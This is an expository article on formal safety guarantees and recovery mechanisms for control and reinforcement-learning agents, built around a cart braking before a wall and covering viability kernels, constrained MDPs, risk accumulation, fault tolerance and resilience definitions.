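# Formal safety guarantees and recovery mechanisms in control and reinforcement learning agents

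## Agents, hazards and failures

In control engineering and machine learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, autopilots, walking robots and programs learning to drive in a simulator are all agents. Some agents can get into situations that are unacceptable even once, such as an aircraft flying into the ground or a robot falling on a bystander.

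Designers can make such an agent safer in two broad ways. One is a formal safety guarantee, which is a proof that, under stated assumptions, the agent satisfies a stated safety property, such as avoiding dangerous states, with certainty or with a stated probability. The other is a recovery mechanism, a part of the agent or the system around it that brings the agent back from hazardous or harmful states, or brings it back faster. The two are often used together, and some proofs depend on the agent's ability to recover. A guarantee applies only when its assumptions hold, while the evidence for a recovery mechanism usually comes from running and timing it, often in a small simulated world very different from the place where the agent will work.

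Most of the theory comes from control theory and reinforcement learning (RL), the study of agents that learn from reward by trial and error. Control theory developed around physical machines, and RL around computer simulations. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) traces both fields to dynamic programming, a method of making present choices by calculating their future costs, and describes how their practices diverged. Control theorists expect a new method to come with a mathematical certificate for the real system, while RL researchers expect it to do well on a standard benchmark. A simulator permits millions of interactions, so an agent can fail in it repeatedly without causing harm. The gap has been narrowing for some years, but the two fields still use different words for the same things.

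### A cart and a wall

A cart is d metres from a wall and rolling straight towards it at v metres per second. Its motor can accelerate it away from the wall at up to 2 m/s², which slows the cart while it is moving forwards and rolls it back once it has stopped. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same system, a car heading for a wall, in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to explain how a component can check a controller's commands at run time and override the dangerous ones.

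The **state** s is what one must know about the present to predict what comes next. For the cart, it is the distance and speed (d, v), because a cart three metres from the wall could be parked or moving at 60 km/h. The **action** a is what the agent chooses at each moment, here the strength of the push, with a negative value driving the cart forwards. The **dynamics** are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Over a short time step Δ, the cart's speed falls by aΔ and its distance falls by vΔ − ½aΔ².

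Real floors are wet, or slope. A **disturbance** w is anything that affects the next state without the agent having chosen it, and with it the dynamics read

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, wₜ),

where t counts the time steps. If a wet floor takes 0.4 m/s² off the cart's best braking, the cart needs 5 m to stop from 4 m/s where a dry floor would have given it 4 m. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, set out the general problem in this form and distinguish two common assumptions about w: either it follows some probability distribution, or it stays within known bounds and may do anything inside them. It need not be random at all, as *Regret-Optimal Control for Finite-State Systems* (2026) points out. This looks like a technicality, but a proof that covers every disturbance within bounds supports a much stronger statement than a proof about likely disturbances.

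A **policy** π, which control engineers call a controller, is the rule the agent uses to pick its action from what it observes. In open-loop control, the controller ignores observations and carries out a fixed sequence, such as "roll for half a second, then brake at 1.5 m/s²". On the wet floor, the cart then slows too little and the controller does not correct for it. In **feedback**, or closed-loop, control, the action depends on the current state. A policy that keeps comparing speed with remaining distance will brake harder when the cart slows less than it should. Real sensors add noise to the state the policy receives, but the cart's sensors are perfect unless stated otherwise.

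| Reinforcement learning | Control theory | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| policy π | controller | the rule for braking |
| environment | system, or plant | cart, floor and wall |
| state s | state x | distance d and speed v |
| action a | control input u | the push away from the wall |
| transition probabilities p | dynamics f with disturbance w | the laws of motion and the wet floor |
| reward r, to maximise | cost c = −r, to minimise | points for arriving early |

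### Reward, and what it leaves open

RL researchers usually combine the dynamics f and the disturbance w into p(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Drawing a random w and applying f produces this distribution, and the next state is certain if w is always zero. A **Markov decision process** (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, these transition probabilities, a numerical **reward** r that the agent receives at each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

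The agent usually aims to maximise its expected return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … averaged over everything random. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value Vᵖ(s) of a policy p is the expected return from starting in state s and following that policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knows its Q-function can improve its policy by picking the action with the highest Q in each state.

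When there are few states and the probabilities are known, dynamic programming solves these equations exactly. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. If each of the cart's two variables is divided into 100 steps, there are 10,000 states to go through; for a robot with twelve variables, there are 10²⁴. Reinforcement learning avoids going through every state by estimating values and policies from samples of experience, which also lets it work when p is unknown. But the agent has to try actions to learn their effects, so the cart has to brake late to find out what happens when it does.

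Reward alone doesn't make an agent safe, even if the agent has learned perfectly. Suppose that hurrying earns the cart 10 points more than driving carefully but causes a crash in one run out of 200, and that the penalty for a crash is 1,000 points. Crashes then lose the cart an average of 5 points per run, so hurrying is still 5 points better, and the policy with the highest expected return is to hurry. A penalty of 3,000 points would make careful driving the better policy, but the designer has to know the crash rate beforehand to choose that number. For this reason, most work on guarantees treats safety separately from return and expresses it as a condition on which states the agent may enter.

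### Hazards and failures

The **failure set** contains the states that the agent must never reach because the harm in them is unacceptable or irreversible. People decide which states it includes. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on assisted motor racing, a race car fails if it is outside the track or touching another vehicle, and the failure set is part of a kind of social contract between operator, public and policymakers about where the car must be safe. The cart fails if it touches the wall while still moving (d = 0 and v > 0), but not if it comes to rest exactly against the wall.

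A **hazardous state** is one in which failure has become more likely but has not happened. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The jet was in a hazardous state during the dive, and the failure would have been hitting the ground. The cart is in a hazardous state when it is in the hazardous strip, the last metre before the wall.

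Other disciplines define "hazard" slightly differently. The machinery standard ISO 12100, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) builds on, uses "hazard" only for the source of harm, such as a hot surface, and "hazardous situation" for a person's exposure to it. By that definition, the wall is the hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies a method from system-safety engineering, defines a hazard as a system state that can lead to a loss under certain environmental conditions, which is close to the meaning used here. Hazard can also be a matter of degree. *Experience Constrained Hierarchical Federated Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale UAV Teams* (2026) gives each state a risk level between 0 and 1 and uses it to derive the probability that a drone is lost there.

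RL experiments contain hazard states and death states in roughly equal numbers. An agent that enters a hazard state is penalized but continues, and experimenters commonly count these visits, whereas an agent that enters a death state has failed at its task. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe RL and found 178 sources of risk, including 36 hazard states and 32 death states.

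There is a third group of states, which are easy to overlook. Braking at 2 m/s² from speed v takes v²/4 metres, so from 4 m/s the cart needs 4 m to stop. Put it 3.5 m from the wall at that speed. It has not failed. It isn't in the hazardous strip either, which is still two and a half metres off. But failure is certain. Full braking over 3.5 m takes 14 off the square of the speed, from 16 down to 2, and the cart meets the wall at about 1.4 m/s. (The braking is still well worth doing, since the impact carries an eighth of the energy it would have had at 4 m/s.)

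An agent therefore cannot stay safe just by checking at each step that it hasn't failed yet. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that a controller that only avoids the failure set from one step to the next may reach a state where no action can prevent failure. In control theory, the viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the cart on a dry floor, these are the states with d at least v²/4.

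By definition alone, the cart that can no longer avoid failure is in a hazardous state, since failure is as likely as it can be. The strip misses this state because it is defined only by distance and ignores speed. Real designs can have the same defect, because designers tend to define hazardous states by something easy to measure. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a walking robot's safe region as all states within a chosen distance of a reference pose, such as standing upright. It is harder to determine whether the robot can still avoid failure from a given state, which depends on its dynamics and on what its motors can do.

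Much of the confusion in this literature arises because papers use the word "unsafe" for different states. Suppose one cart is parked half a metre from the wall, a second is at 3.5 m moving at 4 m/s and is doomed to crash, and a third has just crashed. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026), the unsafe states are the failure set, which includes only the crashed cart. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) use the word in the same way in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, so the doomed cart is "safe but unviable" in their terms. Their own example is a car on a slope too steep for its engine, and they note that usage differs across the field. Hobbs and colleagues call the doomed cart's state unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) applies the word to both the doomed and the crashed carts.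 *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists "recovery from unsafe states" as a property of its method, where "unsafe" means outside a chosen safe set to which the system can still return, as the parked cart can.

These differences affect what a result means. A cart parked in the strip can routinely recover from its "unsafe" state, but a doomed cart cannot. Readers therefore have to check which states a paper calls "unsafe" before comparing its numbers with another paper's. The terms "hazardous" and "failure" distinguish the two cases.

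### Two claims about the cart

Suppose somebody has built a policy for the cart and wants to recommend it. They might say that it never hits the wall, or that it gets out of the strip quickly.

"It never hits the wall" is a claim about every run, from every permitted starting state, under every disturbance allowed for. A single crash refutes it, but successful runs can't prove it unless they cover every possibility. The claim must also restrict the cart's starting states, because no policy can keep a cart that starts at 3.5 m and 4 m/s from hitting the wall.

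"It gets out of the strip quickly" is a claim about time, and it applies only to carts that have entered the strip. If a cart enters at 1.5 m/s and pushes back as hard as it can, it stops after 0.75 seconds, about 0.44 m from the wall. It then rolls back and leaves the strip 0.75 seconds later, for a recovery time of 1.5 seconds. A cart entering at 2 m/s would just touch the wall at rest and be out after 2 seconds. A cart that enters any faster crashes, however good its recovery policy. At 4 m/s a cart needs 4 m to stop, so between 4 and 5 m from the wall it can still avoid the failure of hitting the wall but not the hazard of entering the strip.

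Neither claim implies the other. A cart that stops half a metre from the wall and stays there never hits the wall, but it never leaves the strip either. Another cart might leave the strip within a second on 99 visits out of 100 and crash on the remaining one, and its average recovery time would still be short. Something similar happens in experiments. In simulation, Daneshmand and colleagues cut falls during training 43-fold on a four-legged robot called Ant, compared with a standard learning algorithm that had no recovery controller. Yet 8.7% of the recovery controller's interventions on Ant ended in a fall, so it did not guarantee safety.

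Simulations like this supply much of the evidence for both claims, and many are far simpler than Ant. A **toy environment** is a small simulated world, such as a grid with a few dangerous cells, in which the experimenter chooses the states, rules and hazards and therefore knows them all. It takes little computation to run, and nobody gets hurt when the agent fails. The cart is a toy environment if it, its floor and its brakes are simulated. Grid worlds accounted for 42 of the 168 experiments that Villalobos-Arias and colleagues counted, and appeared in 26 of the 72 papers.

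## What a formal safety guarantee promises

"The cart never hits the wall" is too vague to prove, because it leaves open where the cart starts, what its floor is like and how it brakes. A provable version specifies all three. Suppose the cart starts at speed v and distance d from the wall, with d ≥ v²/3.2, on a floor that reduces its braking by at most 0.4 m/s². If it brakes as hard as it can until it stops, and then stays put, it never touches the wall while moving. This holds because the cart always brakes at 1.6 m/s² or more, so it stops within v²/3.2 metres, and the wall is at least that far away.

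### The parts of a guarantee

This claim has five parts: the property, the system, the starting states, the assumptions about dynamics and disturbances, and the claim's strength and time span. Changing any of them produces a different claim, which may be false. The table shows the effect of such changes for a cart starting at 4 m/s. The original claim holds for this cart if it starts at a distance of 5 m or more.

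| Part | Original claim | Changed claim | Effect at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | never touches the wall while moving | never enters the last metre | the cart needs 6 m |
| System | brakes act at once | brakes act 0.1 s late | the cart needs 5.4 m |
| Starting states | d ≥ v²/3.2 | any d above 1 m | false: from 3.5 m the cart crashes |
| Assumptions | floor takes off at most 0.4 m/s² | floor takes off at most 0.8 m/s² | the cart needs 6.7 m |
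| Strength and horizon | certain, for all time | certain, for one second | any start beyond 3.2 m will do |

The one-second version of the guarantee holds for a cart at 3.5 m, but on the worst permitted floor that cart crashes 0.13 seconds after the guarantee expires.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, combine the same parts into a general problem statement for robots that learn, and note that a guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure written into such a statement. The safety property can apply to a whole trajectory rather than to single states. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over some period must stay below a limit. A single moment of fast driving doesn't break that rule, so the paper labels whole trajectories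 safe or unsafe.

In published work, the assumptions are often longer than the claim. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) proves that an agent keeps its expected safety cost under a limit in every episode while it is still learning the dynamics of its environment. The proof needs five assumptions. Three are that the noise is Gaussian, that the true dynamics differ from a prior model by no more than a known amount, and that at least one policy is safe under every model this bound allows. The other two concern smoothness and how fast data can reduce uncertainty. Some assumptions are unavoidable, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without any prior knowledge of the dynamics.

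### Sets the agent never leaves

A proof about all future time cannot follow an endless run step by step. Control theorists get round this by finding a set of states that the agent never leaves. A set S is **invariant** under a policy π if

s₀ ∈ S implies sₜ ∈ S for all t ≥ 0,

whatever the permitted disturbances do. If S contains no failure states, an agent that starts in S never fails. It is enough to check a single step from each state in S: if every such step lands in S, the following step does too, and so on without end.

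On a dry floor, the states with d ≥ v²/4 form an invariant set for a cart under full braking, because the distance to the wall and the cart's stopping distance shrink by the same amount as it slows. The same set is not invariant if the cart coasts. As Hobbs and colleagues stress, invariance is a property of the system and its controller together, so it is undefined until a controller is chosen. A **controlled invariant set** requires only that each state in it have at least one available action that keeps the next state in the set. The policy that picks those actions doesn't have to be known.

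The **viability kernel** is the largest controlled invariant set that avoids the failure set F. For a system without disturbances, its formula in *Safe Value Functions* is essentially

K = { s : some policy keeps sₜ outside F for all t ≥ 0 when s₀ = s }.

If there are disturbances, the policy must succeed against all of them. *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), a paper on controlling a vehicle's orientation, uses this version and notes that any safe set that a known policy keeps invariant lies inside the kernel. No guarantee of permanent safety can therefore cover a starting state outside the kernel. If the floor may be wet, the cart's kernel shrinks from d ≥ v²/4 to d ≥ v²/3.2. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) also applies the idea to a model of the world economy, with a maximum for atmospheric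 carbon and a minimum for output.

The cart at 3.5 m and 4 m/s lies outside the kernel. Even under full braking on a dry floor, it hits the wall after 1.29 seconds. A monitor that checks ten times a second whether the cart has hit the wall will correctly report no failure twelve times before the collision.

Roboticists call such a situation an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable Collision States* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does, with obstacles that may be moving. For a system without momentum, as LaValle (2020) explains in *The region of inevitable collision*, the region of these states is no larger than the obstacles. With momentum, it can have a very different shape. For example, a small aeroplane that has flown into a winding cave may have plenty of air around it but no way to avoid a crash. In that case, the region includes the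 whole cave and the stretch outside from which the pilot can no longer avoid entering it.

How much this matters depends on the system. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) compute viability kernels for two simplified models of running. They start with an 800 by 800 grid of state-action pairs and discard those that lead immediately to a fall. Then they discard pairs that lead to a state with no remaining actions, and repeat this step until a pass removes nothing. For a dry-floor cart that acts ten times a second, the same procedure would remove the state at 3.5 m and 4 m/s only on the thirteenth pass. But in the running models the later passes removed almost nothing, so a runner that could avoid falling on the next step could nearly always keep running.

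### Three strengths

The strongest kind of guarantee gives failure a probability of zero:

P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) = 0.

A worst-case proof, like the one for the braking cart, implies that failure has probability zero and slightly more, because it rules out failure under every permitted disturbance. An event with probability zero can still be possible, as with a fair coin that lands heads forever. The probability of failure cannot be zero under every set of assumptions. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so if it acts on every part of the state, as Vignola and colleagues assume, each step has a tiny chance of landing in any region, including the failure set. A designer who wants certainty has to assume bounded disturbances.

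A weaker guarantee allows a small probability ε of failure over a horizon of T steps:

P(sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ T) ≤ ε.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires a robot to stay inside its safe set over the whole horizon with at least a chosen probability. Brunke and colleagues' "probabilistic" level of safety instead applies the probability to each constraint at each time step separately. Safety "with probability 99.9%" can therefore mean very different things in two papers.

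The weakest of the three limits an average. A **constrained Markov decision process** (CMDP) is an MDP with an added cost c, which is positive when something undesirable happens, and a budget B. The agent maximises its expected return subject to

E[c(s₀, a₀) + γc(s₁, a₁) + γ²c(s₂, a₂) + …] ≤ B.

RL researchers like this form because the cost has the same structure as the reward, so existing algorithms need little change. It suits resources an agent may reasonably use up, such as battery charge. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) cites a budget of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, as typical of the field.

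Suppose the cart has a cost budget of 25 per run, with no discounting. Each time step in the hazardous strip costs 1 and a crash costs 10,000. One policy stays out of the strip but crashes once in 500 runs, for an average cost of 20. Another spends 30 steps in the strip on every run and never crashes, for an average cost of 30. Only the policy that crashes is within budget. Raising the cost of a crash to a million would rule it out, but a policy that stayed out of the strip and crashed once in 40,000 runs would still be within budget. The highest permitted crash rate is the budget divided by the cost of a crash, so it is zero only if the budget is zero.

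*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) criticises expected-cost limits because many safe runs can average out a rare catastrophe. It adds that rare events are hard to estimate from samples. Over 100 test runs of the crashing policy, there is an 82% chance of no crash and a measured average cost of zero. Otherwise the measured average is at least 100, so neither result is close to the true expected cost of 20.

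A budget can still produce a stronger guarantee if the designer chooses the cost well. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that if failure costs 1 and everything else costs 0, the expected total cost equals the probability of failure, provided a run can fail only once. If the agent can enter the failure set repeatedly, the expected total cost is the expected number of visits, which is at least the probability of any visit, so a budget of 0.001 still keeps the probability of failure at or below 0.001. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to connect budgets on expected cost with limits on the probability of failure.

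*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a discounted safety budget penalises later violations less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as only 0.0066, so a policy that crashes at that step on every run still satisfies a budget of 0.01.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of the difference between a limit that holds on average and one that holds with certainty. The agent can go left, which earns a reward and does one unit of damage, or right, which ends the run. Suppose the limit is one unit of damage per run. To earn a reward and stay within the limit with certainty, the agent must go left once and then right. It has to remember what it has already done, so the paper adds the remaining damage allowance to the state. If the limit applies only on average, the agent can choose its action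 by coin toss at each step. It then does one unit of damage per run on average, but two or more units in a quarter of runs.

Wagner and colleagues argue for a budget of zero wherever a violation would be catastrophic, because they consider no positive amount of catastrophic failure acceptable. Since costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. This is a sound ideal, but aviation regulators work with positive numbers because they have to certify aircraft that fly through real weather. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also notes that hard constraints need accurate models and make an agent more cautious. It recommends them where one violation is catastrophic, and soft constraints for preferences, training in simulation and violations from which the agent can recover.

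Some guarantees limit expected cost, but only with high probability. In Vignola and colleagues' result, that probability is over the data the agent happens to collect. At 95% confidence, up to one learning process in 20 may break the limit, and in the others an individual run may still end in a crash because the limit applies to the average cost.

### Risk per step and risk per run

A small risk at each step can add up to a large one. If each step independently carries a probability p of failure, the probability of at least one failure in T steps is

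1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

If the risk of failure per step, p, is one in a million and the number of steps, T, is a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. A cart that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in under 28 hours. Over 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, its chance of failure is only about 0.1%, so a short test would almost certainly show no failures. If the risk per step never falls, failure becomes certain in the long run, which is why a guarantee with a positive p needs a horizon.

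We can still add up the risks without assuming independence. *Green SARC* (2026), a paper on limiting the resources that AI agents consume, proves, for example, that if each of K approved actions has a probability of at most δ of exceeding its budget, the expected number of breaches is at most Kδ. For the cart's million steps this sum is 1, which is uninformative as an upper limit on a probability because no probability can exceed 1.

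The true figure may be far lower. If one cart in a million leaves the factory without brakes and crashes at once, and the others never crash, the chance that a cart has crashed is one in a million at every step and also over the whole run. The same per-step risk is therefore compatible with almost any whole-run risk, and a designer who knows nothing about how failures cluster has to plan for the sum of the per-step risks. To keep the risk over a million steps below one in a thousand, the designer has to limit the risk at each step to one in a billion.

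The problem also arises outside physical machines. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) analyses a system that releases a prediction only if doing so raises the risk of harm by less than a set amount. Many acceptable releases could still add up to an unacceptable risk, so the paper separately assumes a limit on the total, and developers have to check that assumption for each deployment.

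### Three doubtful cases

Suppose an engineer proves that a cart moving at 4 m/s on a dry floor can stop before hitting a wall 4.5 m away. The floor turns out to be wet, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. The proof is still correct and still a formal safety guarantee, but only for a cart on a dry floor. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid where the real system departs significantly from that model. Calling a machine "provably safe" without naming the model therefore omits the part of the claim most likely to be wrong.

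A cart parked on a level floor with its motor permanently off is certain never to hit the wall. No safety guarantee is stronger, but the cart is useless. Learning agents tend towards the same solution. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents in Island Navigation, a grid world surrounded by water, that became so cautious after early penalties that they stayed out of the water but never completed the task. Wagner and colleagues report that Constrained Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm for CMDPs, often ends up with low cost and poor reward when the budget is zero. A safety guarantee therefore needs a separate claim about performance, such as that the cart will reach a loading bay within a minute. Inaction can also be unsafe, since a cart moving at 4 m/s with its motor off can still roll into the wall, and an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air.

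Lastly, suppose the cart has made 1,000 test runs without a crash, but nobody has proved that it is safe. The runs are evidence, and statistics can turn them into a modest guarantee. If the true crash rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be about 5%, so the test excludes higher rates with 95% confidence, provided that the runs are independent and resemble those the cart will make in use. Under those assumptions, this is a proved but loose bound on the probability of failure. A bound ten times tighter needs about ten times as many clean runs. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation calls a failure "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. To support that figure with 95% confidence by testing alone, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a failure.

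## What a recovery mechanism promises

"The cart gets out of the strip quickly" is also too vague to prove. It doesn't specify how fast the cart may be going when it enters, how long "quickly" is, or whether the cart may roll straight back in. A provable version is that, on a dry floor, a cart that enters the last metre at 2 m/s or less and pushes back as hard as it can gets out within 2 seconds, without touching the wall while moving. On this floor, the recovery time in seconds equals the entry speed in metres per second, so a cart that enters at 1 m/s is out after one second. If a wet floor reduces the acceleration from the push by 0.4 m/s² in both directions, the highest safe entry speed falls to about 1.8 m/s and the longest recovery takes about 2.2 seconds.

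A recovery claim has to specify which states the agent can return from, which states it returns to, which disturbances it can withstand on the way, and the time limit, if there is one. The mechanism could be, for example, a reset button, a second controller, or a policy trained for recovery.

### Closure and convergence

Computer scientists worked out the general form of recovery guarantees for networks of computers in which some machines may crash or send wrong messages. *Closure and convergence* (Arora and Gouda, 1993) defines tolerance of a class of faults by two conditions. **Closure** means that faults, however many occur, cannot take a system that starts in a legal state outside some larger set of states. **Convergence** means that once the faults stop, the system returns to a legal state.

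Gärtner (1999), in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, illustrates this with a program that alternates a variable x between 1 and 2. A fault can set x to 0, so the programmer adds a rule that sets x to 1 if it is 0. The legal set P is then {1, 2}, and the larger set T, which Gärtner calls the fault span, is {0, 1, 2}. If something sets x to 3, no rule applies and the program never recovers. Gärtner calls x = 0 "illegal" and x = 3 "untolerated". The programmer could enlarge T by adding a rule for 3.

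In the cart example, the fault is a shove from behind that gives a resting cart a speed of up to 2 m/s towards the wall. The legal states are those from which the cart can still stop before the strip, and T is the viability kernel, d ≥ v²/4. A cart resting 1.5 m from the wall and shoved to 2 m/s needs 1 m to stop, so it enters the strip, halts 0.5 m from the wall and rolls back out, as convergence requires. But if a second shove at the same speed arrives while the cart is stopped there, it again needs 1 m and crashes, so closure fails. The engineer can restore closure only by assuming that fewer faults can occur, for instance that shoves strike only carts at rest outside the strip.

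Closure is a claim about avoidance because it means that the system never leaves T, the set of states from which it is guaranteed to recover. If a crash lies outside T, convergence is of little use without closure, because the system could still leave T and crash. A self-stabilising program needs no boundary because it recovers from every possible state, so its T contains them all. A cart can't be self-stabilising, because no braking policy undoes a collision.

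Gärtner argues that any program doing non-trivial work needs redundancy to tolerate faults, meaning states or actions that it never uses when nothing goes wrong. The cart's redundancy is spare braking. If it always brakes at the last possible moment, it can't recover from any shove on the way.

### Detectors and correctors

Arora and Kulkarni, in *Detectors and Correctors*, ask which components a fault-tolerant program must contain. A **detector** checks whether some condition holds, as an alarm or a watchdog timer does. A **corrector** also restores the condition when it doesn't hold, as a reset procedure does. They require a detector never to signal the condition falsely, to eventually signal a condition that persists, and to keep signalling until the condition ends. They set no limit on how long "eventually" may be, so an alarm that sounds an hour after the cart entered the strip could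 qualify, provided the cart was still there.

Their running example is a program that reads the value stored at a memory address, where a fault may have removed the address from memory. With a detector alone, the program checks that the address is present before reading, so it never returns a wrong value but may never return one at all. With a corrector alone, it restores the missing address, perhaps from disk, but doesn't wait for this before reading, so it may return a wrong value at first but eventually returns the right one. With both, it restores the address and waits for the check before reading, so it returns only the right value.

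These three programs illustrate three kinds of fault tolerance. The table applies them to a cart heading for a loading bay. The cart must stay out of the strip, and somebody shoves it on the way.

| Kind of tolerance | Obeys the rule throughout? | Finishes the job? | The shoved cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | yes | perhaps not | stops short of the strip and locks its brakes |
| Nonmasking | not at first | yes | enters the strip, backs out and drives on to the bay |
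| Masking | yes | yes | stops short of the strip and drives on to the bay |

Arora and Kulkarni prove that, under some conditions on how the programmer builds the fault-tolerant program from the original, fail-safe programs contain detectors, nonmasking programs contain correctors, and masking programs contain both.

A mechanism that only brings the agent back provides nonmasking tolerance. Whether that is good enough depends on the rule. It may be fine for "stay out of the strip", which a cart can break and then obey again, but it's useless for "don't hit the wall". Gärtner calls nonmasking tolerance the field's "ugly duckling" and notes that research has concentrated on systems that never break the rule. When a system can't both keep the rule and finish the job, engineers often prefer to give up the job. The ground control system of the Ariane 5 rocket could carry on after one component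 failure, but after two in succession it would stop in a safe state, because protecting the cargo and the launch site mattered more than launching.

### Coming back and staying back

A cart that leaves the strip after half a second and re-enters it a moment later has recovered in some sense, but not a useful one. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore define resilience by two time limits. **Recoverability** is the ability to return within a time α, and **durability** is the ability to stay for at least a time β afterwards. They write this in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time:

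R(φ) = ¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ.

Here φ is the condition to restore, such as "the cart is outside the strip". The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "throughout". The formula is true if φ stays false until some moment within the next α time steps and then stays true for β steps. If φ is already true at the start, recovery takes no time and only the durability condition remains.

Chen and colleagues also measure how well a run meets the two limits. The first score is α minus the recovery time, and the second is how long the run then stays recovered minus β. Suppose the cart acts ten times a second, with α at 20 steps and β at 600. It leaves the strip after 15 steps and stays out for 450. Its scores are 5 and −150, because it recovered half a second early but re-entered the strip 15 seconds too soon.

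The simpler requirement "at some point within α, φ becomes true and stays true for β" is more lenient than Chen and colleagues' test, which counts only the first return to φ. Suppose a cart leaves the strip after 5 steps, gets bumped back in 2 steps later, and leaves for good at step 18. It passes the simpler test because its second exit came in time and lasted, but it fails the stricter one because its first exit lasted only 2 steps. Chen and colleagues chose the stricter test so that a run's recovery time is unambiguous.

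A system that recovers faster may stay recovered for less time. In *An STREL-based Formulation of Spatial Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure both properties in distance instead of time. They give the example of a solar-powered rover with enough charge for 9 km. On one route, it reaches a place where it can recharge after 7 km and can keep recharging for the next 17 km. On another, it reaches such a place after 8 km but can keep recharging for the next 27 km. Neither route is better on both measures, so the method keeps both and lets the user choose.

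The two measures together can still miss a bad recovery, because they depend only on whether φ is true. *A Mathematical Framework for Resilience* (De Lara, 2017) requires the whole path of states and actions after a disturbance to be acceptable. By that standard, a cart that stays out of the strip only by running its motor at full power every few seconds might not have recovered, even though its position is fine.

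### Safety properties and liveness properties

In computer science, a **safety property** states that something will not happen, whether or not it would cause harm. An example is that a program never puts a message into a full buffer. A **liveness property** states that something must happen, for example that the program finishes. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the claims one has to prove about a program into these two types. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

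Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. A violation of a liveness property has no such point, because any finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies the property.

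"The cart never touches the wall while moving" is a safety property, and the point of violation is the impact. "The cart eventually leaves the strip" is a liveness property. A cart that has stood in the strip for a week might still leave tomorrow, so no test, however long, can refute the claim. (By the same definitions, "the cart never reaches the loading bay" is a safety property too.)

Adding a deadline turns a recovery promise from a liveness property into a safety property. "The cart leaves the strip within ten steps" is a safety property because, if the cart is still there after ten steps, nothing it does later can undo the violation. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) discusses this shift for real-time systems. A promise to respond within a certain time behaves much like a safety property because time keeps advancing until the deadline arrives, so Henzinger defines safety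 and liveness relative to conditions such as the progress of time.

A return by a deadline (a safety property) and an eventual return (a liveness property) can both be proved, but by different methods. Alpern and Schneider explain that safety proofs use an invariant, while liveness proofs use a well-foundedness argument, which finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever.

Suppose the floor has a finite but unknown number of icy patches, and each one delays the cart's retreat for a moment. The number of patches still to cross keeps falling and can't go below zero, so the cart gets out eventually. But we can't derive a deadline from this, because we don't know how many patches there are.

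We can prove a deadline on the dry floor by adding to the state a clock that counts the steps the cart has spent in the strip. A cart that enters at 1 m/s or less needs at most ten steps to get out. Each step of full push adds one to the time spent and subtracts one from the time still needed, so their sum never exceeds ten. The states in which this sum is at most ten form an invariant set, and the proof has the same structure as the one about the wall.

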